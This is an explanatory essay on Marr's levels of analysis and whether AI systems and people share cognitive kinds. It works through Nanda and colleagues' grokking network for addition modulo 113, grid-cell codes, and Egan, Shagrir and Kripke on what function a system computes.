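# Marr's levels of analysis and whether AI systems share cognitive kinds with humans

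## Marr's three levels and what a cognitive kind is

Marr's levels of analysis are three questions about anything that processes information: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical material the procedure runs in. David Marr, who studied vision in brains and in computers, set them out in the first chapter of his book *Vision*, and cognitive scientists have used them ever since. Marr (1982) meant them as a guide to explaining one system at a time, but researchers now also use them to compare two. Computer programs write essays, translate and do sums, all of which people do by thinking, so researchers ask whether program and person have the same kind of capacity or merely produce similar results. They often answer in Marr's terms, saying yes because the two compute the same thing, or no because they do it by different steps. Whether either answer is sound depends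 on what the levels are and what makes two capacities the same kind.

### The cash register

Marr explained the levels with a supermarket cash register. The most abstract level concerns what the register does, which is addition. Addition maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, so (3, 4) goes to 7, and it has properties that hold however the numbers are written. Order and grouping make no difference, adding zero changes nothing, and every number has an inverse that gives zero when added to it.

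Marr's analysis at what is usually called the computational level covers both what the register does and why it should add the prices rather than, for instance, multiply them. His explanation of the "why" starts from what shoppers think fair. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which goods reach the cashier should not change the bill, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each. Someone who buys an item and returns it for a refund should end up having spent nothing. These expectations match the properties of addition, and Marr concluded that they define it, which makes addition the right operation for a shop.

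Marr's claim that the four rules define addition is a little too strong. Any operation that obeys them forms what mathematicians call a commutative group, and there are many besides ordinary addition, such as adding hours on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. A cash register whose totals wrapped round to zero at 100 dollars would also obey all four, taken as rules about the operation, but it would undercharge customers. To exclude it, Marr's list would also need the rule that adding a priced item to the basket increases the bill. Two devices can therefore satisfy the same list of constraints and still compute different things, so the accuracy of a claim about the computational level depends on how well the task has been described.

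A cash register needs a way of writing numbers and a procedure for combining them. Marr called these the representation and the algorithm, and together they make up the algorithmic level. He defined a representation as a formal system that makes certain information explicit. The decimal numeral 37 makes explicit that the number is three tens and seven ones, while the binary numeral 100101 breaks the same number into powers of two. Decimal makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, and binary makes it easy to see whether it is a power of two, but neither format does both. Cash registers mostly use decimal digits, add the rightmost ones first and carry when a column exceeds 9. That procedure depends on the format and wouldn't work with Roman numerals, which have no columns to carry between and make even simple sums awkward. An engineer can usually choose among several procedures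 for the same format, some quicker and others more tolerant of small errors.

The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the algorithm, which in the register are wires and transistors. Marr compared the register with a child who adds two numbers on paper, working from right to left. The child, he wrote, "may be using the same algorithm" as the register, while "the physical realization of the algorithm is quite different". The algorithms could also differ, since a child might count on her fingers or simply remember that 3 and 4 make 7. Marr's other example is a machine that two engineers built out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, which plays tic-tac-toe by the standard procedure that cannot lose. Philosophers use the term multiple realization for cases where one kind occurs in systems that differ in relevant physical ways, and they disagree about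 how often it happens with mental kinds.

Marr thought that the levels constrain one another only loosely, leaving a wide choice at each. Hardware does favour some algorithms over others. A brain has something like ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, while a conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates, so algorithms that do many things at once suit the brain better.

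### From questions to kinds

Marr's levels, as described so far, do not sort systems into groups. They set out what to find out about a device, and Marr's own chart of them consists entirely of questions. *Leveling the Field*, by Kersten, West and Brook, compares four accounts of levels in cognitive science. It places Marr's at one end of a scale, where a level is a perspective for the investigator, and that of the AI pioneer Allen Newell, who regarded a level as "a property of nature", at the other.

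*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses Marr's levels as a tool for investigating AI systems. It starts from the task a language model was trained on, which is known for certain. The model was trained to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text, so it should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even where commonness ought not to matter. In one test the paper reports, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because people write 30 more often. Asking what the model computes led to a good prediction here, without anyone having to decide whether it counts in the sense that people do.

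Identifying the domain of cognition with one of Marr's levels is a further step that needs its own argument. Similarly, a doctor can ask every patient's weight, but patients of the same weight form a medical kind only if something else of medical interest goes along with the weight. The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi takes the step on the ground that computational explanations succeed because the mind contains fairly self-contained processes for them to describe. In response, Weiskopf (2024), in *Computation as the Boundary of the Cognitive*, finds the identification "puzzling, bordering on a category error" and points out that cash registers have computational analyses without being cognitive. Zoe Drayson, also responding to Khalidi, calls the step a bold one in *Marr's Levels and Ontology*.

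That last condition is the core of the notion of a kind. The notion comes from the nineteenth-century philosophers of science William Whewell and John Stuart Mill, who thought that a good classification groups things that share many properties, so that general statements about the group are true. Khalidi (2023), in *Cognitive Kinds*, adds that the properties go together because causes connect them. He does not require a hidden essence, and he allows that some members may lack some of the usual properties. Rupert (2013), in *Memory, Natural Kinds, and Cognitive Extension*, requires less, and takes kinds to be whatever groupings the successful sciences rely on for induction and explanation. A cognitive kind, then, is a grouping of mental states, processes or capacities whose members share many properties for a common reason, so that findings about some carry over to others.

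Episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's own past, is a plausible example of a human cognitive kind. Researchers originally connected it with the hippocampus, a small structure in the temporal lobe, by studying patients with brain lesions and experimenting on animals. They then applied the conclusion to healthy people whom nobody had examined. This was reasonable because people have much the same memory system, which makes one person's memory for events resemble another's in many ways. Memories formed on a Tuesday are also a clearly defined group, but studying a dozen of them would reveal nothing in particular about a thirteenth. Even for episodic memory, such generalizations have limits. Khalidi reports evidence that the hippocampus also plays a part in perception, attention, working memory and language, so activity there is a poor sign that someone is remembering an event.

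How far findings about some members of a kind apply to the others depends on how narrowly the kind is defined. Rupert made this point about a thought experiment by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in which Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes in a notebook what he would otherwise remember. If memory as a kind includes the detailed properties that memory researchers study, the notebook is excluded because it lacks them. Rupert worries that a kind broad enough to include notebooks would have too thin a description to explain anything. The same problem arises for a kind meant to include both people and AI systems. They can easily share the property of producing correct sums, but few further findings about a person follow from it.

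### Evidence for membership and what makes a member

An observer can have good reason to put two systems in one kind without knowing what makes them members of it. In *The Individuation of Cognitive Kinds*, a commentary on Khalidi's book, Zina Ward distinguishes evidence that something belongs to a kind from what makes it a member. Her rumbling stomach indicates that she is hungry, she observes, but the rumbling is not part of what hunger is.

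Ward suspects that Khalidi, in discussing children's concepts, conflates what makes something the kind of thing it is with how we recognize it. A small child who responds to animals in distinctive ways understands much less than an adult, yet psychologists credit her with the concept of an animal, partly because she is on course to acquire the full adult version. Ward takes the child's likely future as evidence, at most, that she already has some version of the concept. In a reply beneath Ward's piece, Khalidi concedes that he sometimes wrote "identification" without making clear that he meant what makes a thing the kind of thing it is, rather than how we recognize or diagnose it. But he stands by the example. He says that what happens in children's heads when they reason about animals is very different from what happens in adults', and that psychologists still ascribe the same concept because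 both are attuned to the same environment. In his view, having the concept therefore consists partly in having a certain causal history. Ward answers that a concept could depend entirely on what is in the head and still stay the same despite considerable variation there. That seems a fair point, and it leaves the example unresolved. They agree on the distinction itself but disagree about whether the child's history is part of what it is to have the concept or only evidence that she has it.

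Whether shared behavior defines a cognitive kind or is only evidence of one matters when comparing machines with people. Suppose a program and a person give the same answers to a large set of problems. If giving the same answers makes them members of one kind, nothing discovered later inside the program can change that conclusion. If the shared answers are only evidence of, say, a shared procedure, examining the program's internal workings can overturn it.

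Marr's own research used behaviour as evidence in this way. In 1976 and 1979, he and Tomaso Poggio published two algorithms for stereo vision, the recovery of depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes. Both algorithms had the same computational theory. Evidence from human perception, mostly from experiments on what observers see, persuaded Marr and Poggio that the brain uses roughly the 1979 algorithm and not the 1976 one. Such experiments can tell algorithms apart because, as Marr put it, different algorithms fail in very different ways when they are pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. Mistakes are therefore often better evidence than successes. Rupert adds a condition to any such comparison. His test for sameness of kind across unlike cases, which he calls "tweak-and-extend", requires existing models of the data that the supposed kind is meant to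 explain, so a resemblance between two sets of results is not enough.

### Three criteria

Each of Marr's levels gives a possible criterion for when two systems share a cognitive kind, and Drayson notes that each has supporters. Khalidi appeals to the computational level. Others appeal to the format of a system's internal representations and how the system transforms them, and still others to states and activities of the brain. Each position contains two claims that people tend to assert together. The first is that matching at the chosen level is sufficient for two systems to share a cognitive kind, and the second is that it is necessary.

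| Criterion | If matching is sufficient | If matching is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Two systems that compute the same thing, for the same reason, share a kind whatever their steps | Systems that compute different things never share a kind |
| Algorithm | Two systems with the same representations and steps share a kind whatever their material | Systems with different representations or steps never share a kind |
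| Implementation | Two systems with the same physical realization share a kind whatever their surroundings or past | Systems with relevantly different physical realizations never share a kind |

Under both the computation criterion and the algorithm criterion, a match at the relevant level is necessary and sufficient for sharing a cognitive kind. The implementation criterion includes only the claim that a match in physical realization is necessary, whatever else must also match. Hardly anyone needs the claim that a physical match is sufficient, and Khalidi would reject it because he thinks the same neural structure can serve different cognitive functions in thinkers with different surroundings and histories.

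"Computes the same thing" is ambiguous, but many writers on AI take it to mean giving the same outputs for the same inputs. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) treats tests of whether a system's outputs resemble people's as closest to Marr's computational level, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a proposal for assessing consciousness in AI, relabels that level "behavioural". The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called a match in outputs alone weak equivalence. Strong equivalence also required the same algorithm running on the same functional architecture, meaning the same basic operations, memory and limits. But a match in outputs leaves out Marr's "why", the reason a system performs that computation. A cash register and a device that totals the week's rainfall both add, but only the cash register does so because adding is fair to shoppers.

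Whether two systems compute the same function also depends on the range of inputs considered. Centaur is a language model that its developers trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments, and it predicts people's choices on tasks outside its training data. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) count it as at most weakly equivalent to people, meaning that it computes the same function by a different process. They also cite tests in which Centaur still fitted people's choices after experimenters had removed the task instructions or made them misleading. But instructions are part of the input, and people presumably change their choices when the instructions change. If so, Centaur and people compute different functions over this wider range of inputs, and Centaur is a weaker example of weak equivalence than it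 seems.

The implementation criterion is similarly loose, because "physical realization" can mean several things. *From cacophony to hierarchy* splits Marr's implementation level into a system's intrinsic causal structure, the functions it serves in a living organism, and the organism's coupling with its environment. A computer chip might match a brain in causal structure but not in the other two.

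Two claims in the table, that a match in computation is sufficient and that a match in algorithm is necessary, cannot both be true if even one pair of systems has the same computation but different algorithms. A person and a computer running Marr and Poggio's 1976 program look like such a pair, although their answers differ in hard cases, so saying that they compute the same thing takes some idealization. The claims that computation is sufficient and that algorithm is sufficient are compatible. Two systems that apply the same steps to the same representations also give the same outputs, so, setting the "why" aside, anyone who accepts a match in computation as sufficient has to accept a match in algorithm as sufficient too.

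Richardson and colleagues hold that matching outputs is too weak a standard, since it leaves open how either system produced them, and that Pylyshyn's strong equivalence is too strict, since a language model is unlikely to run the brain's algorithm and has no need to. They propose an intermediate standard, which they confusingly also call "strong equivalence." Under it, two systems match to the extent that they share seven features of working on a problem, including trying and revising, returning to the same material over time, and responding to resistance from it, however each system does so. None of Marr's three questions directly covers these features.

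## How trained networks add numbers modulo a prime

Testing the three criteria requires a task that everyone describes in the same way and a machine whose workings researchers have examined in some detail. Small neural networks that do modular addition meet both conditions much better than a chatbot does. Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, the modulus, as hours do on a clock. For example, 5 plus 4 modulo 7 is 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. The numbers being added run from 0 to 6, so there are only 49 possible sums. Nobody can check a machine on every ordinary sum, but a researcher can test a network on every modular sum and determine whether its answers match a careful person's.

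### The network and its late jump

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing.

The network takes two numbers and an equals sign as input. It first replaces each number with a list of 128 learned values, called its embedding. An attention layer with four "heads" then combines information about both numbers at the equals sign. Each head computes how heavily to weight one number against the other. The result passes through a layer of 512 simple units, or neurons, and a final step turns their activity into a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

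The network receives each number as a bare symbol, with nothing in the input to indicate that 5 follows 4. Its task is to fill the gaps in a large table of these symbols. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study that trained transformers on such tables, compared the task to a Sudoku. It also pointed out that adding modulo 96 and multiplying the non-zero numbers modulo 97 are the same task with the symbols renamed, so a network that receives only symbols has no way to distinguish them.

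In one run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the division table modulo 97. The network answered the training questions almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps, but it took close to a million to do as well on the held-out questions, and it improved very little on them in the first 100,000. They named their paper after this late jump from memorizing to generalizing, which they called "grokking", a word the novelist Robert Heinlein invented for deep understanding. According to Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a researcher discovered grokking by forgetting to stop a training run before going on vacation.

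The network trained by Nanda and colleagues followed the same pattern in less training. It soon got every training pair right, but it did poorly on new pairs for roughly 10,000 passes through the data before its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues had worked out that the finished network turns numbers into waves of a few particular frequencies, so they could look for those waves at earlier stages of training. At each stage they measured the network's performance with only those waves and with the waves removed. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorized the training pairs. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes the wave mechanism formed, and the network relied on it more and more, even for the pairs it had memorized, while its accuracy on new pairs stayed flat. That accuracy jumped only when the memorized answers disappeared, over the next few thousand passes.

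Nanda and colleagues attribute the last phase to weight decay, a standard training rule that keeps shrinking a network's weights. The wave mechanism solves the task with smaller weights than memorizing the answers requires, so weight decay favours it. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or some similar pressure. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise attributes grokking to competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one, and according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the memorizing part interferes with the general one until the general one catches up. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark also produced grokking in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and removed it from networks trained on tasks like this one.

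For several thousand passes, the network answered the 3,830 training pairs correctly while its way of computing the answers changed. An observer who saw only its answers to those pairs could not have told the early network from the late one.

### From numbers to angles

The trigonometric algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in the trained network begins by turning each number into an angle. The number *a* becomes the angle *wa*, where *w* is 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. Each angle falls on one of 113 equally spaced marks around a dial. At frequency 1, the numbers sit around the dial in their usual order. At frequency 14, each number lies 14 marks, or about 45 degrees, beyond the one before, so 8 ends up right beside 0 (8 × 14 is 112, one mark short of a full turn). The network represents the angle's cosine and sine rather than the angle itself. These are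 the horizontal and vertical positions of a point on the circle, and the algorithm works on them.

The next step is to get from the angles of *a* and *b* to the angle of their sum. With the angles themselves this would be plain addition, but with sines and cosines it takes multiplication, by two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

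sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

A transformer can multiply because an attention head multiplies a weighting by a stored value. In the 2023 network, two of the heads had weightings and values that both varied as waves of a single frequency, so their output contained the products that the trigonometric identities require. The other two heads mostly made the waves larger, and the neuron layer did the rest of the combining. This step doesn't need to subtract 113, because an angle that passes a full turn is already back at the start.

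The network then scores each candidate answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This takes one more identity:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

The values cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) don't depend on the numbers being added, so the network can store them in its output weights. Geometrically, the network rotates the point for the sum backwards by the angle of *c* and measures how close it lands to angle zero. The score is 1 if *c* is right and smaller otherwise. The network then adds up *c*'s scores at several frequencies.

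For 5 + 4 modulo 7 at frequency 1, the marks are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart, so 5 goes to 257.1 degrees and 4 to 205.7. The cosine and sine are about −0.223 and −0.975 for 5, and −0.901 and −0.434 for 4. Putting these into the first two identities gives −0.223 and 0.975, the coordinates of the point at 102.9 degrees, two marks round from zero. The scores for the seven possible answers are as follows.

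| Candidate answer *c* | Marks away from the right answer | Score, cos(*w*(9 − *c*)) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0 and 4 | 2 | −0.22 |
| 5 and 6 | 3 | −0.90 |

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains without trigonometry that the network represents numbers as rotations and composes them. The summary is good but omits why the network uses several frequencies.

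### Why one frequency is too few

With a modulus of 7 and one frequency, the right answer scores well above the others. With 113 marks on the dial, the neighbouring mark scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, which is only 0.0015 below the right answer. Choosing another frequency doesn't widen this gap. Because 113 is prime, every frequency from 1 to 112 spreads the numbers over all 113 marks, so some wrong answer is always exactly one mark away. The frequency only changes which wrong answers are closest. At frequency 14, they are the ones 8 too high and 8 too low.

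A lead of 0.0015 is enough for a correct answer, because the network's answer is whichever number scores highest. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, prove that a network whose neurons are sine functions can do modular addition without error using only two of them. But training also pushes the network to give the right answer nearly all of the probability, which depends on the size of the lead. To turn 0.0015 into a lead of 10 points, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 6,500, which requires large weights, and weight decay penalizes those.

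Adding frequencies is a more efficient way to widen the right answer's lead, because the wrong answers that score nearly as high differ from one frequency to another. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so its total is close to zero, while the right answer's is 2. An answer that is 16 off scores 0.994 and 0.961 at those two frequencies, but about −0.65 at frequency 52. (Nanda and colleagues print −0.56, apparently with two digits swapped.) The network they studied most closely learned to use frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

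### The evidence from 2023

Any quantity that depends only on the sum modulo 113 is a mixture of waves in that sum, so it is not surprising to find waves in such a network. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) uses this fact to track how much of a network's internal activity reflects the sum, and notes that yes-or-no indicators of each possible sum span the same mathematical space as the waves. Even a perfect lookup table, with a score of 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other, would break down into waves, but it would need all 56 distinct frequencies in equal amounts. The trigonometric algorithm is distinctive because it needs only a few frequencies.

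Nanda and colleagues found that only six of the 56 frequencies were noticeably present in the embeddings, and that the later parts of the network used five of those. The map from the 512 neurons to the 113 answers was almost entirely a combination of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder was under 0.55% of the map's size. The neurons' activity along those ten directions matched the predicted sine or cosine of *w*(*a* + *b*), with 93% to 98% of the variance explained. Five cosines of the form cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores, of which there are more than 1.4 million, one for each pair of numbers and each candidate answer.

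A formula can explain much of the variance in a network's activity even if the network does not depend on what the formula describes. To test for dependence, Nanda and colleagues altered the trained network and measured the effect on its loss, which rises as the network gives less probability to the right answer. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

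| Change to the trained network | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| 433 neurons replaced by formulas with a single frequency each | 0.00000025 |
| Neuron activity kept only along the ten key directions | 0.00000012 |
| All but the key frequencies removed from the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Neuron activity along the ten key directions removed | 5.27 |
| For comparison: equal probability for all 113 answers | 4.73 |

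Removing most of the network's activity slightly improved its performance, so that activity was apparently leftover noise. Removing the ten directions made the network worse than random guessing. The results also held for four more networks trained from different random starting points. Each used three or four key frequencies, a different set each time, and failed without them.

The evidence is strongest for the end of the calculation and weaker for the middle. The single-frequency formulas fit 433 of the 512 neurons well, but not the other 79, and an approximate formula for a neuron does not establish the order of the network's steps. Later researchers have disagreed about how the network gets from the two angles to the angle of the sum. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), for instance, deny in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that trained networks form that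 angle in the way the 2023 account describes.

There is much less controversy over whether the networks use a few frequencies. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same algorithm in a recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time and has no attention heads. At the two frequencies for which the paper gives figures, the predicted waves in the sum fit the network's last layer with an error below 1%. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the account to multiplication modulo 113, where earlier analysts had seen a confusing mix of frequencies. The pattern became clear once the analysis ordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The network had in effect learned the renaming that Power and colleagues described.

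### How people do the same sums

A person computing 87 + 64 modulo 113 would normally add to get 151, notice that this is more than 113, and subtract 113 to get 38. Both operations work on decimal digits, as in Marr's cash register. The network uses no digits or carries, and it does not test whether a total has passed 113.

With a small modulus, people often count instead. To find the time five hours after 9 o'clock, they can count 10, 11, 12, 1, 2 around the clock face. This is closer to the network's method because the numbers lie on a circle and wrap around automatically. But counting takes one step per hour, so adding 11 takes longer than adding 2, whereas the network takes the same fixed steps for every pair. The clock face also has only one arrangement, with neighbouring hours side by side, while the network uses several, each of which scatters neighbours differently. Many adults remember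 the answers to familiar cases, such as that five hours after 9 is 2, and don't calculate them.

Marr advised looking at how methods fail. Someone who counts round a dial can easily end up one place off. In the 2023 network, an answer that is one off gets one of the lowest scores. With the five frequencies weighted equally, it scores about −2, while the highest-scoring wrong answer, at 2.6, is 16 away from the right one. The network's real weights are unequal and could change the order of the highest-scoring wrong answers, but an answer one off would still score very low. A partly trained or slightly damaged network should therefore make mistakes that look strange to a person.

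Somebody who can add modulo 113 can add modulo 114 straight away, or add three numbers instead of two, because the same rule applies. The 2023 network cannot take in a different modulus. In Huang and Li's experiments, networks with ordinary neurons, trained to add lists of numbers modulo a prime, fell to chance on lists much longer than those they had trained on, while networks with sine neurons stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training lengths. So the exact match between the 2023 network and a person covers only the 12,769 pairs of numbers that the network can take as input.

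### Periodic codes in the brain

All of that concerns what people do deliberately. The trigonometric algorithm may still resemble something in the human brain. For some twenty years, neuroscientists have proposed that the mammalian brain uses a code of this general type to keep track of the animal's location.

The proposal concerns grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires at many places in a room, which form a regular triangular lattice. The cells are grouped into modules, and the lattices within a module have the same spacing and orientation and differ only in position. *Locations in the Neocortex* describes a module's activity as a bump that moves across a small tile as the animal walks. When the bump leaves one side of the tile, it comes back in at the other, so many places in the room produce the same activity and a single module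 specifies position only up to its spacing.

Suppose, to simplify, that a rat runs along a 15-metre track and has two grid-cell modules, one that repeats every 3 metres and another that repeats every 5. At 8 metres from the start, the first module registers 2, the remainder of 8 divided by 3, and the second registers 3, the remainder of 8 divided by 5. No other whole number of metres on the track gives that pair. If the rat walks 4 metres further, the first module goes from 2 to 0 and the second from 3 to 2, a pair that matches only 12 metres. Each module does its own modular addition, with no carry between them. Mathematicians call this way of writing numbers a residue number system. The Chinese remainder theorem, which *Position Estimation Based on Grid Cells and Self-Growing Self-Organizing Map* applies to grid cells, guarantees that remainders for periods with no common factor uniquely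 identify every whole number below the product of the periods.

Burak, Brookings and Fiete (2006), in *Triangular lattice neurons may implement an advanced numeral system*, suggested that grid cells encode a rat's position in this way, and Fiete, Burak and Brookings (2008), in *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location*, developed the idea. Although every cell fires in many places, Fiete and colleagues calculated that a few modules with periods of roughly 1 to 10 metres could pick out a unique position over the whole range in which rats forage, with capacity to spare for correcting errors. They also argued that the code's arithmetic makes it easy to update a position as the animal moves.

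Later work supports parts of this. *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells* describes the discrete modules that the proposal requires and that recordings have since revealed. *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* draws on recordings of 1,330 grid cells in three rats. The researchers decoded location only in the two rats with several recorded modules, because decoding was most reliable in those two. This fits the claim that modules work in combination, but the arena was 1.5 metres square, far too small to test whether the code stays unambiguous over long distances.

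It is still unclear whether the brain uses the full capacity of such a code. *From A to Z* notes that, under certain assumptions, the capacity is greatest when the spacings of the modules share no common factor. *Robust and efficient coding with grid cells* reports that researchers have disagreed about how finely tuned the spacings must be. *A principle of economy* instead proposes that the modules form a hierarchy from coarse to fine, with the largest spacing setting the range. That code would resemble the successive digits of an ordinary numeral more than a set of remainders.

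Grid cells most resemble the trained network in how they are grouped. Most of the network's 433 well-fitted neurons respond to one frequency each, much as a grid cell belongs to one module. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) suggests why grid cells might divide in this way. It models them as a recurrent network whose activity combines several frequencies, and finds that under biological constraints the best code puts unrelated frequencies into different neurons. The network's frequencies also act somewhat like modules with different spacings. At frequency 14 the wave almost repeats every 8 numbers, so it works as a slightly imprecise remainder modulo 8. But a grid module with a spacing of 3 metres has the same activity at 2 metres and at 5, whereas each of the network's frequencies gives all 113 numbers separate positions, even if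 some are close together. The network also multiplies sines by cosines, which a bump of activity moving across many grid cells need not involve.

This evidence has even less bearing on human arithmetic, and most of it comes from rats. A 2026 review, *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance*, covers evidence for grid cells or grid-like signals in people, but it is about navigation. *Efficient and flexible representation of higher-dimensional cognitive variables with grid cells* shows how the same cells could represent quantities other than location, but this is a theoretical possibility, not a finding about numbers. "Unlike human methods" is a fair description of what the network does when compared with a person working out 87 + 64 modulo 113 on paper. It goes too far as a claim about the human brain in general, which may well add periodic quantities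 whenever a person walks across a room.

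## Is computing the same thing enough?

A careful person and the network that Nanda and colleagues trained give the same answer to every sum modulo 113. Under the computation criterion, they have the same kind of capacity if they compute the same thing, but philosophers of cognitive science have used "compute the same thing" in at least three ways. On Frances Egan's mathematical reading, Marr's computational level specifies only a mathematical function. On Oron Shagrir's environmental reading, it specifies the function and why that function suits the system's surroundings. On Khalidi's historical reading, it specifies what the system is for, which depends partly on the history that produced it.

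### The mathematical reading

Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, quote a 1995 paper in which Egan describes Marr's top level as "a mathematical characterization of the function(s) computed". For example, according to Marr, the retina blurs the image and then measures, at each point, how fast the changes in brightness are themselves changing. The places where this quantity passes through zero are often the edges of objects. For Egan, the formula for this operation is the whole computational theory. The theory doesn't depend on the incoming numbers standing for light, so a device that did the same thing to pressure readings would compute the same function. Egan's *In Defense of Narrow Mindedness* makes the general point that what a state represents plays no role in making it the computational state it is. She calls talk of edges a "gloss", which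 connects the mathematics to the ability that psychologists wanted to explain.

This reading suits comparisons with machines, since Egan, in *Reply to Matthen*, applies mathematical content to both biological and artificial computers. But she holds that the gloss, not the mathematics, connects a computation with a cognitive domain such as vision. Using her reading in the computation criterion therefore requires the further claim that the mathematics alone is enough for a shared cognitive kind. The retina and the pressure device are an obvious reason to doubt that claim.

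The person and the network give the same answer for all 12,769 pairs of numbers that the network accepts. The four rules that Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, took to define addition do not identify the function that the person and the network share, because ordinary addition and addition modulo 113 both obey them. The two operations also agree whenever the total is 112 or less, which is true of 6,441 of the pairs, slightly more than half. Someone who saw a system's answers to only those pairs could not tell which operation it performed.

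A fifth rule, about order, would separate them, as with the cash register that wraps round at 100 dollars. If one basket costs more than another, it should still cost more after the same item is added to both. Addition modulo 113 breaks this rule, because adding a one-dollar item to baskets at 112 and 111 dollars gives bills of 0 and 112. For whole numbers of cents, with refunds as negative numbers, only ordinary addition satisfies all five rules. Under these rules, adding a fixed amount *c* must rearrange the whole numbers without changing their order, which is possible only if every number moves the same distance. Since 0 moves to *c*, that distance is *c*.

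Modular addition is similar to, but more regular than, a function that Saul Kripke invented in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). His "quus" gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and who now answers 125 to 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that this person always meant quus by "plus", so that the right answer is 5, and asks what fact about the past rules this out. The person's earlier answers fit both functions. Dispositions to give answers don't help much either, because nobody is disposed to answer correctly about numbers too long to read, and people are also disposed to make mistakes.

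Marr's rules exclude quus. 60 quus 0 is 5, which breaks the rule for zero. Quus also breaks the rule for grouping, since (50 quus 10) quus 1 is 5 while 50 quus (10 quus 1) is 61. Modular addition passes all these checks, so it is harder to rule out. Kripke's sceptic would also ask how anyone knows that a person means the rules to cover every number and not just those below 57.

Kripke extended the puzzle to machines. A machine accepts only finitely many numbers and can break down, so its behaviour fits many functions. He thought that what counts as a breakdown depends on what the machine's designer intended. The 2023 network cannot take in the number 200, and its answers fit two rules equally well, though the rules can differ for such numbers. One rule divides the total by 113 and keeps the remainder. The other subtracts 113 once if the total is more than 112. The network's totals never exceed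 224, so the rules agree on all 12,769 pairs of inputs, but for 200 + 50 the first gives 24 and the second gives 137.

Which function the network computes is open to question even within its range. Shagrir raises this question in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation* against Egan's 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*. On Egan's account, a system computes a mathematical function under some mapping from its physical states to mathematical values, and one device can have several such mappings. Shagrir's example is an electronic gate that can be either an OR-gate or an AND-gate. Suppose that its output voltage is high when at least one of its two inputs is high, and low otherwise. The gate is an OR-gate if high voltage is mapped to 1 and low to 0, and an AND-gate if the mapping is reversed.

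| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high stands for 1 | If low stands for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | high | 0, 1 gives 1 | 1, 0 gives 0 |
| high, low | high | 1, 0 gives 1 | 0, 1 gives 0 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The gate computes OR when high voltage stands for 1, and AND when low voltage does. Shagrir connects the gate to pressure sensors and a moving arm in two different ways. The gate is physically the same in both arrangements, but OR explains when the arm moves in one and AND explains it in the other. He concludes that something outside the gate determines which function it computes, and he proposes that this is what the voltages represent. In *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan acknowledges the threat to her position that if representation is only a gloss, then the computational description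 is partly a gloss too.

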